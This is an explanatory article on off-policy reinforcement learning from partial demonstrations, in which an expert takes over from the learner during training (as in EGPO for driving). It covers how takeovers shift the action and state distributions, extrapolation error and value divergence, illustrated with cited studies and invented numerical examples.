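# Learning from partial demonstrations in off-policy reinforcement learning: distribution shift when some transitions come from an expert

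## What is a partial demonstration, and how does an off-policy learner use it?

In a driving lesson, the student drives while the instructor watches. When a crash looks likely, the instructor takes over for a few seconds, steers out of trouble and hands back control. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a training method, EGPO, on this lesson. EGPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions through trial and error. The program being trained is called the learner. The expert that takes over can be a person, another trained program or a safety controller. A takeover is one or more consecutive steps in which the environment receives the expert's action instead of the learner's, and the record of those steps is a partial demonstration. It is partial because the expert shows only parts of the drive, and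 the learner's mistakes largely determine which parts.

Takeovers keep a bad driver out of accidents while it improves. The resulting data set mixes the learner's actions with the expert's, and current systems typically train on all of it. How a reinforcement learner turns data into behaviour explains why this can cause trouble and why people do it anyway.

### States, rewards and action values

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. In MetaDrive, the driving simulator used in the EGPO experiments, the state includes the car's speed, heading and distance to the road edge, and the action sets steering, acceleration and brake. The learner receives a reward for progress along the road, with a bonus of 20 on arrival. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for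 choosing actions, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$ under that rule.

The learner's goal is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arrival bonus of 20 that is a hundred steps away adds about 7.3 to the return now. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the action value as the return to expect after taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

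$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

The first action in this definition can be any action, even one that $\pi$ would never select, such as an instructor's hard swerve. Only the steps after it have to follow $\pi$. Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$ gives the state value $V^\pi(s)$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

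Nobody can compute these values exactly for a car in traffic, so the learner estimates them. Q-learning, the simplest algorithm for the job, needs one transition $(s, a, r, s')$ at a time. It forms a target $y$ and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose $Q(s,a)$ is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 8, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises from 5 to 5.32.

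The target contains another estimate, the 8. Training an estimate towards such a target is called bootstrapping. It lets the value of a distant reward spread backwards through the data one transition at a time, without waiting for the end of the drive. Errors spread the same way. If the 8 is too high, so is the 5.32, and so is any estimate that later bootstraps from it. Q-learning provably converges to the right values if it uses a lookup table and every action is tried again and again in every state. A guard is there to prevent that kind of repeated trying. The proof also no longer applies once a neural network replaces the table, as any large task requires, and François-Lavet and colleagues warn that errors can then spread and make learning slow or unstable.

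Steering is continuous, so the maximum over $a'$ would mean a search through infinitely many angles at every update. Actor-critic methods avoid the search with two networks. The critic estimates $Q$. The actor is the policy, and it supplies the next action in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')$$

Training then shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. EGPO builds on one such method, soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. SAC's actor update takes only the states from the stored data and samples new actions from the actor for the critic to score. In plain SAC, an expert's action therefore influences the actor only through the critic.

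### Why the data may come from someone else

Discarding each transition after one use would be wasteful, especially on a physical robot, so most of these systems keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the program draws random batches. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the program can then use each transition in many updates, and that random draws break up the correlation between neighbouring steps.

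The policy changes during training, so much of the buffer comes from older versions of the learner. These old data bias an on-policy method, which learns about the policy that is acting now, but an off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another produced. The one-step update is off-policy because it doesn't depend on who chose $a$. The reward and next state depend only on $s$ and $a$, and the learner chooses the follow-up action $a'$.

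An off-policy update can use actions that the current policy didn't choose, so an expert's transitions can be stored in the replay buffer. In principle, an instructor's correction is no different in kind from an action the learner took an hour ago under an older policy. This justifies only the form of the update, and the buffer may still lack the experience the learner needs.

### The record of a guarded step

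Under guard, the plain transition $(s,a,r,s')$ becomes ambiguous, because a takeover involves two actions. The proposed action $a$ is what the learner chose. The executed action $\hat a$ is what reached the environment. A flag $c$ marks who was in control, and the rule that sets it is the switch: the instructor's judgement in a real car, a formula in EGPO. With $a^E$ for the expert's action,

$$\hat a = c\,a^E + (1-c)\,a, \qquad \text{record} = (s,\ a,\ \hat a,\ c,\ r,\ s')$$

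Two consecutive steps of a drive, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Field | Learner in control | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | 1.2 m from the kerb, drifting right | 0.7 m from the kerb, drifting right |
| Proposed action $a$ | steer 0.1 right | steer 0.1 right |
| Executed action $\hat a$ | steer 0.1 right | steer 0.4 left |
| Takeover flag $c$ | 0 | 1 |
| Reward $r$ | 0.8 | 0.7 |
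| Next state $s'$ | 0.7 m from the kerb | 1.0 m from the kerb |

The executed actions follow a mixed behaviour policy, a blend of the learner's policy and the expert's that depends partly on the switch.

In the takeover column, the reward of 0.7 and the recovery to 1.0 m resulted from steering left. In the framework that Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) present in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the reward and next state always come from the executed action, whichever action the system trains on. The record does not show what steering right would have done. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, point out that nobody can sensibly try the refused action in the real world, because it was refused as dangerous.

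In practice, systems keep different parts of the full record. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) stores both actions and the flag but no reward, because its method infers what is desirable from the human's behaviour. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trains robot arms, uses a single action, a flag for its source, the reward and an end-of-episode marker. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot hands, stores all transitions in one buffer and also puts the human ones in a second, so that training draws on them more often.

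### Full demonstrations and expert labels

Learning from experts is older than takeovers, and two earlier arrangements are easy to confuse with them.

One type of demonstration is the full demonstration, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) used in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. They recorded humans playing Atari games and loaded the recordings into the replay buffer before the learner started playing. Their algorithm, DQfD, first trained on these recordings alone. Once it began to play, its own transitions filled the rest of the buffer, with new ones overwriting old ones, while the human data stayed permanently. A strong algorithm without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up with DQfD. In 14 of 42 games, DQfD ended up playing better than the best human demonstration it had seen.

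But those humans played from their own positions and never had to recover from the learner's mistakes. A full demonstration shows how to play well from the states that good play reaches, while a partial demonstration starts where the learner has just gone wrong. The content of partial demonstrations therefore changes as the learner improves, because a better learner makes different mistakes.

The other arrangement is expert labelling. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, address a weakness of plain imitation. A policy that copies the expert with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states, where it makes more. At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100, which allows a mistake at every step.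 Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner's policy act, records the states it visits, asks the expert what it would have done in each, and retrains the policy on all the answers so far. The extra loss then grows with $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. With $u = 1$ and the same figures, that term is 1. The factor $u$ is small when an expert can quickly repair the learner's error, and a takeover helps only under the same condition.

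DAgger's data set contains pairs of a state and an expert action, without a reward or a next state. In the basic version, after the first round, the expert labels states but does not act. These labels are enough for imitation, which only has to match the expert, but the one-step $Q$ update also needs the reward and next state. A takeover supplies them because the expert acts in the environment. Mu and Su (2023) note in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* that a learner that only copies cannot outperform the demonstrator.

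The term "partial demonstration" describes how data are collected, and a method need not use them for reinforcement learning. HG-DAgger, a later variant of DAgger, collects partial demonstrations by letting the supervisor decide when to take control, but it only imitates them and ignores the stretches that the learner drove.

### Who the expert is, and what each kind can supply

In the main EGPO experiments, the expert was a policy trained through long reinforcement learning, and it completed 86% of unseen test drives. Such a policy can compute a probability for any action, including the one the learner has just proposed. EGPO triggers a takeover when that probability is too low. An engineer who already has such an expert hardly needs the learner, but Peng and colleagues planned to replace the expert with a human and ran a first trial of this. More recent work uses trained experts differently.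 In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, and the human remains only as a backup.

A human supplies one action at a time without probabilities, so a learner that needs the human's action distribution has to estimate it. Zhao and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the interventions, but note that there is no human data to fit in states that only the robot visits. In their recordings, operators hanging a decorative knot acted consistently when picking it up but inconsistently where the task demanded precision.

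Human corrections are also not reliably better than the robot actions they replace. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Judged by reference values for each task, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% by chance. The corrections can still be useful, because a modest advantage adds up over many steps, but a learner cannot assume that each one is correct.

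Unlike the other two, a safety controller can guarantee safety. Krasowski and colleagues describe controllers that check each proposed action against a model of the system and replace any action they cannot verify as safe. The replacement may be a random draw from the verified actions, the verified action nearest to the proposal, or the output of a fixed failsafe controller, which is the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the whole safe set. If the system starts in a safe state, it stays safe for the whole episode, but only if the model covers everything relevant to safety. The check is also conservative and may reject harmless actions. The guarantee does not extend to completing the task. A car that brakes to a halt may be safe but will never arrive, so a buffer full of failsafe actions contains little information about how to finish the drive.

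### Why store the expert's transitions at all

A designer could use takeovers only for protection and train on the learner's own steps, but the human's steps are also useful training data when rewards are sparse. Zhao and colleagues give their robots 10 points for completing a task and subtract 0.05 at every other step. A beginner almost never completes a task alone, so nearly all of its steps receive the same penalty. When a human takes over and finishes the task, the critic gets its first large positive target, and bootstrapping can carry that value back to earlier steps, including those the learner took.

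Without the takeover steps, the record would also end at the moment the learner got into trouble. The target for the learner's last step would still need a value for the next state, but the buffer would hold no transition from that state to ground it. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) lists interaction cost, failures during contact and limits on exploration as the main constraints on training real robots, and each of these makes a rescue that has already been recorded more valuable.

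The human trial of EGPO gives some idea of the possible gain. With one person supervising on a single training map, the learner reached 90% success in 15,000 steps, of which the human drove only a small part. A safe reinforcement learning method without an expert took 185,000 steps to reach a similar level, and plain imitation of 15,000 steps of human driving failed to produce a satisfactory policy. The comparison tests the whole method, including the guard and extra training terms, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from storing the takeovers. The stored takeovers can also cause difficulty because they may be far from anything the current policy would do, yet they share a buffer with transitions that are close to it.

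## How do takeovers change the data?

The distance between the stored actions and the learner's own depends on the learner, the expert and how control switches between them. We can calculate this distance for one moment of driving, using invented numbers.

The car is near the edge of the road, and the learner can either keep straight or steer back. It keeps straight with probability 0.8 and steers back with probability 0.2. The expert steers back with probability 0.95 and keeps straight by mistake with probability 0.05. Steering back earns a reward of 1, while keeping straight takes the car off the road and earns −10. The episode ends either way, so an action's reward is also its value. The expert takes over whenever the learner proposes to keep straight.

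In 100 visits to this state, the learner proposes to steer back 20 times, and the car does so. In the other 80 visits, the expert takes over, steering back 76 times and keeping straight 4 times. The executed actions are 96% steering back and 4% keeping straight, so the average reward in the data is $0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times (-10) = 0.56$. Alone, the learner would leave the road in 80 of the 100 visits and average $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-10) = -7.8$, so the rewards in the buffer overstate how well it drives.

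Sorting the records by takeover flag makes them more misleading. In the 20 steps that the learner controlled, it steered back every time and averaged a reward of 1. In the 80 takeover steps, the expert averaged 0.45 and caused all four crashes. The learner looks like the better driver because the switch blocked its bad proposals, so they don't lower its average.

### The mixed behaviour policy

An action can reach the environment in two ways: the learner proposes it and the switch lets it pass, or the switch refuses the learner's proposal and the expert chooses the action. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability of a takeover when the learner proposes $a$ in state $s$. With $\pi$ for the learner's policy and $\pi^E$ for the expert's, the mixed behaviour policy $\mu$ is

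$$\mu(a|s) = \pi(a|s)\,\big(1-\phi(s,a)\big) + \pi^E(a|s)\,F(s), \qquad F(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\,\phi(s,a')$$

Here $F(s)$ is the total probability of a takeover in $s$. For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral.

In EGPO, Peng and colleagues set $\phi$ to 1 if the expert's probability for the proposed action is below a threshold, and to 0 otherwise. At the road's edge, a threshold of 0.5 would block keeping straight and allow steering back, so $F = 0.8$ and $\mu(\text{back}) = 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, as in the count above. The four crashes enter the data because the switch does not check the expert's own choice. Li and colleagues use the same formula for a human guard, with the person's judgement in place of the threshold.

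Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, analyse a switch that depends only on the state. It equals 1 in states where the expert takes over and 0 elsewhere, whichever action the learner has just drawn:

$$\mu(a|s) = T(s)\,\pi^E(a|s) + \big(1-T(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

This is the general formula with the same $\phi$ for every proposal. If $T = 1$ at the road's edge, the expert acts on every visit, even when the learner would have steered back anyway, and 95% of executed actions steer back. If $T = 0$, only 20% do.

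The data depend on when the expert takes over as well as how often. If the expert took over on a random 80% of visits, regardless of the proposal, the takeover rate would match the original example, but only $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 80\%$ of executed actions would steer back, and the average reward would drop from 0.56 to −1.2. Switching based on the proposal even gives a higher average reward than the expert driving alone, which averages 0.45, because the learner's good proposals are all executed and the expert, who sometimes makes mistakes, replaces only the bad ones.

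Neither formula describes human supervisors well. When *Q-OIL* compared the robot's current action with the best available one, the ratio of their values was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases better, so the paper models takeovers as depending on recent history. On held-out data, only 17.5% of the takeovers this model predicted actually happened, compared with 11.4% for a model based on the current action and 8.4% for random guessing.

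The same person also varies in when they take over. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to complete a whole episode themselves after five failures in a row, so takeovers also depend on earlier episodes. With a human guard, $\mu(a|s)$ is therefore an average over the histories that led to $s$, and the probability of $a$ on a particular visit may be quite different from that average.

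### Action shift, state shift and missing consequences

Takeovers change which actions, states and outcomes appear in the records, and how often. They don't change the environment, and each record still correctly describes what its executed action did. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a mismatch between training data and what a learned policy visits as a data problem, not as evidence in itself that the environment has changed.

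Action shift is the difference between the executed actions and those the learner would choose in the same state. One measure sums the absolute differences in action probabilities, which gives 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that share no action. At the road's edge, the sum is $|0.96-0.2| + |0.04-0.8| = 1.52$. The example has no state shift, because the learner would reach that state unaided and the episode ends right afterwards.

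State shift appears when the drive continues. On a road with three such edges in a row, where leaving the road still ends the drive, the learner alone would reach the third edge in $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of drives, but under guard it reaches it in $0.96^2 = 92\%$. The first edge would account for about 81% of the learner's edge visits if it drove alone, but it accounts for only 35% in the guarded data. The same thing happens in real training runs. In EGPO, guarded drives succeeded at the expert's rate from the start, so the buffer soon contained stretches of road that the learner could not yet reach reliably by itself.

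When the expert overrides a proposed action, the data lacks the outcome that action would have had. The learner proposed leaving the road 80 times, and the buffer contains none of the 80 crashes that would have followed. Its only evidence that keeping straight is bad comes from the four times the expert made the same mistake. If the expert had always steered back, the critic would have to guess the value of keeping straight, which can lead to extrapolation error, a wrong value estimate for an action that is rare or absent in the data.

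When a guard prevents more accidents, the training data contain fewer examples of them. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person oversaw an agent for four hours as it learned Atari games, and prevented every catastrophe where the catastrophes were simple. The human-guarded training of Li and colleagues produced about 30 collisions in 30,000 steps, while an unguarded SAC learner had about 2,760 in a million steps. However, recording crashes does not guarantee that an agent will learn from them. The unguarded agent in *Trial without Error* failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on newer data.

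Takeovers can also prevent good outcomes. Xue and colleagues describe a learner that wants to overtake a slow car and an expert that prefers to stay behind it. If the expert takes over whenever the two disagree, the car never overtakes, and the buffer has no data on whether overtaking would have worked.

Action shift and missing consequences overlap but are different problems. Action shift is a change in how often each action appears, so reweighting the records could in principle correct it. Reweighting can't supply an outcome that never appears, because there is no record to weight.

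### How large can the state shift be?

Xue and colleagues bound the state shift by the takeover rate and the difference between the two policies. They describe where a policy spends its time with the discounted state distribution, in which earlier steps count for more:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s) + \gamma\,p_1(s) + \gamma^2 p_2(s) + \dots\right]$$

Here $p_t(s)$ is the probability that a drive under $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$.

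The state shift $D = \|d_\mu - d_\pi\|_1$ is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the two distributions. Like the measure of action shift, it lies between 0 and 2.

The proof starts from a known lemma, which a short calculation recovers. Let $d_0$ be the distribution of starting states, and let $P_\pi$ move a distribution of states one step forward under policy $\pi$. Then $d_\pi = (1-\gamma)d_0 + \gamma P_\pi d_\pi$, and the same holds for $\mu$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

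$$d_\mu - d_\pi = \gamma\,(P_\mu - P_\pi)\,d_\mu + \gamma P_\pi\,(d_\mu - d_\pi)$$

The first term on the right is new difference, which arises because $\mu$ and $\pi$ act differently in the same states. Its size is at most $\gamma$ times the average action shift. The second term carries the existing difference one step forward. That step cannot enlarge it, so its size is at most $\gamma D$. Solving for $D$ gives the lemma:

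$$D \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\|\mu(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\|_1$$

For a switch that depends only on the state, $\mu - \pi = T(s)(\pi^E - \pi)$. Substituting this yields their Theorem 3.2:

$$\|d_\mu - d_\pi\|_1 \le \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\|\pi^E(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\|_1, \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\left[T(s)\,\|\pi^E(\cdot|s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\|_1\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\|\pi^E(\cdot|s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\|_1}$$

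The factor $\beta$ is a takeover rate that gives more weight to states where the expert and learner disagree strongly. The bound is small if takeovers are rare, or if the expert does almost what the learner would have done when taking over. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reuses the theorem as a lemma in its analysis of a driving method.

With realistic numbers, the theorem gives little information. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount that Xue and colleagues use, the multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. They set their switch so that the expert takes over in fewer than 5% of steps. Suppose the rate is exactly 5%, and that expert and learner differ by 1.5 in the takeover states, as they do at the road's edge. The bound is then $99 \times 0.05 \times 1.5 \approx 7.4$, but the distance can never exceed 2. With the other values unchanged, the bound would fall below 2 if takeovers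 occupied less than about 1.3% of steps, or if the two policies differed by less than about 0.4 during them. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is only 9, and the original takeover rate and policy difference give an informative bound of about 0.68.

The bound can exceed 2 even when the shift is small, because it allows for the worst case, in which every changed action leads to states that the learner would otherwise never visit and the two paths never meet again. A car that the expert nudges back towards the middle of its lane may soon be where it would have been anyway. The theorem supports the general advice to keep takeovers few and mild, but an engineer can't use it to work out how much shift a particular buffer contains.

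The theorem also covers fewer systems than it may appear to. Xue and colleagues write that their analysis gives insight into earlier methods including EGPO, but the substitution in the proof fails for EGPO because its switch depends on the proposed action. Suppose the expert and learner are the same policy, which steers back with probability 0.6 and otherwise keeps straight, and the switch hands control to the expert whenever the learner proposes to keep straight. The right-hand side of the theorem is zero because the policies are identical, but the car steers back in $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 84\%$ of visits instead of 60%. On a longer drive, the states would differ too.

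The lemma still holds for such switches and yields a replacement. A takeover moves a total probability of $F(s)$ away from the refused actions and onto the expert's choices, so the action shift is at most $2F(s)$ and

$$\|d_\mu - d_\pi\|_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\left[F(s)\right]$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this version is informative only if takeovers make up fewer than one step in 99. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the human controlled about 27% of steps.

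### Why takeovers are not a random sample of states

Real guards take over for a reason, so the expert's transitions don't start from a fair sample of the states on the guarded drive. In *Res-HIL*, the operator takes over when the robot's motion is likely to cause failure or damage and lets go once the robot can recover, so the expert's data come mostly from states where failure or damage is likely. Takeovers at random moments would start from a fair sample. *RLIF* (2023) includes random takeovers in its experiments, set to fill 30%, 50% or 85% of steps.

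Actions that rescue an agent from trouble may be wrong in other situations. In a driving study by Li and colleagues, human supervisors typically slowed the car down to rescue it, and the trained agents then tended to drive slowly and yield often at intersections. The quality of human actions can also differ between takeovers and full demonstrations. In *Q-OIL*, the average human action during a takeover implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action in the same state, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. An estimate of the expert's skill from full demonstrations may therefore overstate their skill during takeovers.

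If a supervisor takes over only to prevent one kind of danger, the expert data covers even less of the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor intervenes only when the lander descends too fast near the ground. That supervisor just ends the attempt. If it instead took over, slowed the lander and handed back control, the buffer would contain expert data on braking but perhaps none on landing.

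Human reaction time also distorts the data. Li and colleagues point out that by the time a human takes over, the learner may already be proposing the right correction, in which case the takeover is recorded alongside a good proposal. Takeovers also end at non-random times. According to *AutoIntervene* (2026), manual takeovers can continue past the recovery into states that the policy already handles, which reduces the share of corrective data.

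The length of takeovers may matter a lot. When Li and colleagues had people intervene rarely but for long stretches, the learner succeeded in 40% of test drives, compared with 83% when people intervened more often, as they usually did. But the 40% comes from a single run, and the method also penalises the first step of each takeover, so rarer takeovers meant fewer penalties as well as different data.

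### How the shift changes as the learner improves

At the road's edge, the expert and the switch can stay the same while the learner gets better:

| Learner steers back | Takeovers | Car keeps straight in the data | Action shift | Average reward in the data | Learner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4% | 1.52 | 0.56 | −7.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 0.95 | 0.725 | −4.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.19 | 0.945 | −0.1 |

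As takeovers become rarer, the action shift shrinks in proportion, but the data also contain less evidence of danger. In the last row, the learner alone would still leave the road on one visit in 10, but the data contain such a crash on only one visit in 200, so the buffer makes the learner look safer than it is.

Takeovers do not always become rarer during training. Peng and colleagues found that they were frequent early in EGPO training and then declined. When Xue and colleagues ran EGPO, the takeover rate stayed high, which they attribute to a switch that reacts to any difference from the expert. An expert whose policy has little randomness makes this worse, because it assigns a low probability to every action except its usual one, even those that would work just as well. In *UniIntervene++*, the agent that decides when to intervene and what to do learns alongside the policy, so all three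 parts of the mixed behaviour policy change during training.

The learner can also move away from the expert as it improves. By the end of training, the robots in *Q-OIL* preferred different actions from the humans in the same states, and the robots' choices had reference values at least as high. For example, a robot might settle on grasping an object from the left after a person had repeatedly corrected it towards the right. As it gets better at its own method, it becomes less likely to repeat the old corrections, so the action shift in those records grows.

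Old corrections remain in the buffer after the learner has changed. If takeovers fill half of the first 10,000 steps and a tenth of the next 10,000, they make up 30% of the stored data even though the current rate is 10%. The learner's own early steps also become outdated. In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of data age without an expert. They trained an off-policy actor-critic method on simulated control tasks, using only transitions that were at least a set number of episodes old. The learner performed worse as this minimum age increased. They attribute the decline to state shift, but older data also come from policies that chose different actions, so the test cannot separate the effects of different states from those of different actions.

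## Why does a learner fail on data it did not generate?

A learner that keeps a lookup table can learn from anyone's data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) sketches the convergence proof for Q-learning. The proof requires bounded rewards, a step size $\alpha$ that shrinks at a suitable rate and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, but it places no condition on who chooses the actions. An expert could choose all of them, as long as it kept trying every action in every state, including those it would normally avoid, such as driving off the road.

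A guard prevents some of those visits. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a table of values trained on a fixed, incomplete data set converges to the correct values for a different environment. In that environment, recorded actions have their recorded outcomes, and any unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table.

If the expert in the road's-edge example never keeps straight, and the switch still replaces every proposal to do so, the buffer contains only steering back, with a reward of 1. Training on executed actions then leaves the estimate for keeping straight at its initial value, although the true value is −10. With initial estimates of 0, the learner rates steering back higher, by 1 to 0, and looks competent, but with initial estimates of 5 it rates keeping straight higher, and more driving with the switch in place won't change that.

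### From a missing action to a wrong policy

A neural network estimates a value for any action, even one missing from the data. The estimate for a missing action is a by-product of training on other actions. Fujimoto and colleagues named the resulting error extrapolation error. It enters training when the learner's policy selects an action $a'$ that the data lack in the next state $s'$.

The critic's estimate for an untried action may be too low as easily as too high, but the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the critic's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The errors average zero, yet the highest of the ten estimates is +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what follows: "maximization selects the optimistic error, and bootstrapping then propagates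 it."

With continuous actions, the action with the highest estimated value tends to be an extreme one. In the data sets examined in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest estimated values were almost always at the limit. Layer normalisation, a common way to stabilise a network, didn't prevent this. There are no data beyond the recorded range to keep the estimates low, so an upward trend the critic learned within that range can continue past it. For example, if an expert's steering corrections range from gentle to firm and the firmer ones worked better, the critic may rate full lock highest.

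Bootstrapping then spreads the error to states that the buffer covers well, such as those on the road before the edge. Suppose that at the edge the critic estimates 3 for keeping straight and 1, correctly, for steering back, so the actor switches to keeping straight. One step before the edge, with no reward on the way and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate becomes $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. A step earlier it is 2.43. A learner that keeps straight will crash, so the true values are −9 and −8.1, and both estimates are too high by more than 10.

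Without a guard, the learner would soon correct its overestimate, because it would keep straight, crash, and train on a reward of −10. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first crash lowers the estimate from 3 to 1.7 and the second to 0.53, below the value of steering back. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help a learner that acts for itself, because they lead it to collect data where it is uncertain. A guard prevents this correction. When the learner proposes keeping straight, the expert steers back, and the buffer gains another record of steering back.

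The guard also makes some training targets depend on the values of actions it keeps out of the buffer. The target for the last step before a takeover uses the value of the learner's own next action, and the expert takes over because that action looks bad. The learner in the original example keeps straight 80% of the time, so 80% of these targets use the estimate for keeping straight, for which the buffer contains no data.

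### When the estimates run away

Value estimates can also grow without limit. For example, a critic with a single weight $w$ might estimate the value of a recorded action as $w$ and the value of the learner's unrecorded action in the next state as $2w$. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the recorded action is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$. If $w$ starts above zero, every update increases it, which also raises the target.

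Records of the learner's own action would stop this. Say that action ends the episode with no reward. Each record of it pulls $2w$ towards 0, and a standard gradient step then lowers $w$ by $4\alpha w$, while each of the other records raises it by $0.8\alpha w$. The weight shrinks to 0 as long as more than one record in six shows the learner's own action. (The one in six follows from the invented factor of 2, so it is no guide to real networks.)

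Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) give a general version in *MAD-TD*, for critics that are linear in fixed features. Let $D_i$ hold how often data policy $i$ visits each pair of state and action, let $P$ be the environment's transitions, and let $\Pi_i$ and $\Pi$ be the data policy and the learner's policy in matrix form. Training is stable if the matrix on the left is positive definite, which makes errors shrink:

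$$\sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P\Pi) = \sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P\Pi_i) + \gamma \sum_i D_i P\,(\Pi_i - \Pi)$$

The first term on the right is what each data policy would contribute if it were the policy being evaluated, and it does not cause the condition to fail. The second term is zero when the learner generated the data with its current policy. Otherwise, the action shift between the policies can make this term large enough for the condition to fail. Critics used in practice also learn their features, so for them the equation is a guide to the mechanism, but engineers cannot use it as a test.

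### Learners trained on another agent's recordings

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method. One agent collected a million transitions, and a second, freshly initialised agent trained on them without ever acting. They ran five random seeds of each of three tests:

- **Final buffer:** the second agent trained on everything the first had experienced during its own training, with strong random noise in the actions to make the data diverse.
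- **Concurrent:** both agents trained side by side from the same growing buffer, but only the first one acted.
- **Imitation:** the second agent trained on recordings of a fully trained expert.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests. In the concurrent test, the gap appeared in every run, although both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. When trained on the expert's recordings, the second agent failed to learn at all. Its critic overrated actions that the expert never took, so the agent soon chose them, and its value estimates diverged.

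Data from a good policy can therefore be worse for this kind of learner than data from a bad one. On two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from just 5,000 steps of random actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) reports the same reversal in a small grid world. DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, failed on expert data with an average return of 0.991 but did well on random data with an average return of 0.796. The random data covered the actions that the learner needed to evaluate. Random data don't always provide enough coverage, though. DQN also failed on random data in another grid world, where only 3.1% of the random episodes earned a positive return.

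Even without a neural network, a learner can fail on data from the best policy. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions, where the only reward is 1 for taking action 1 in the first state. The best policy alternates between the actions, and the data contain one example of each. Their learner estimates an action's value in a new state from examples of the same action in other states. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it correctly values the two recorded choices at 5.26 and 4.74, but it also assigns 5.26 to action 1 in the second state. Because 5.26 is higher than 4.74, it keeps choosing action 1 there and earns nothing.

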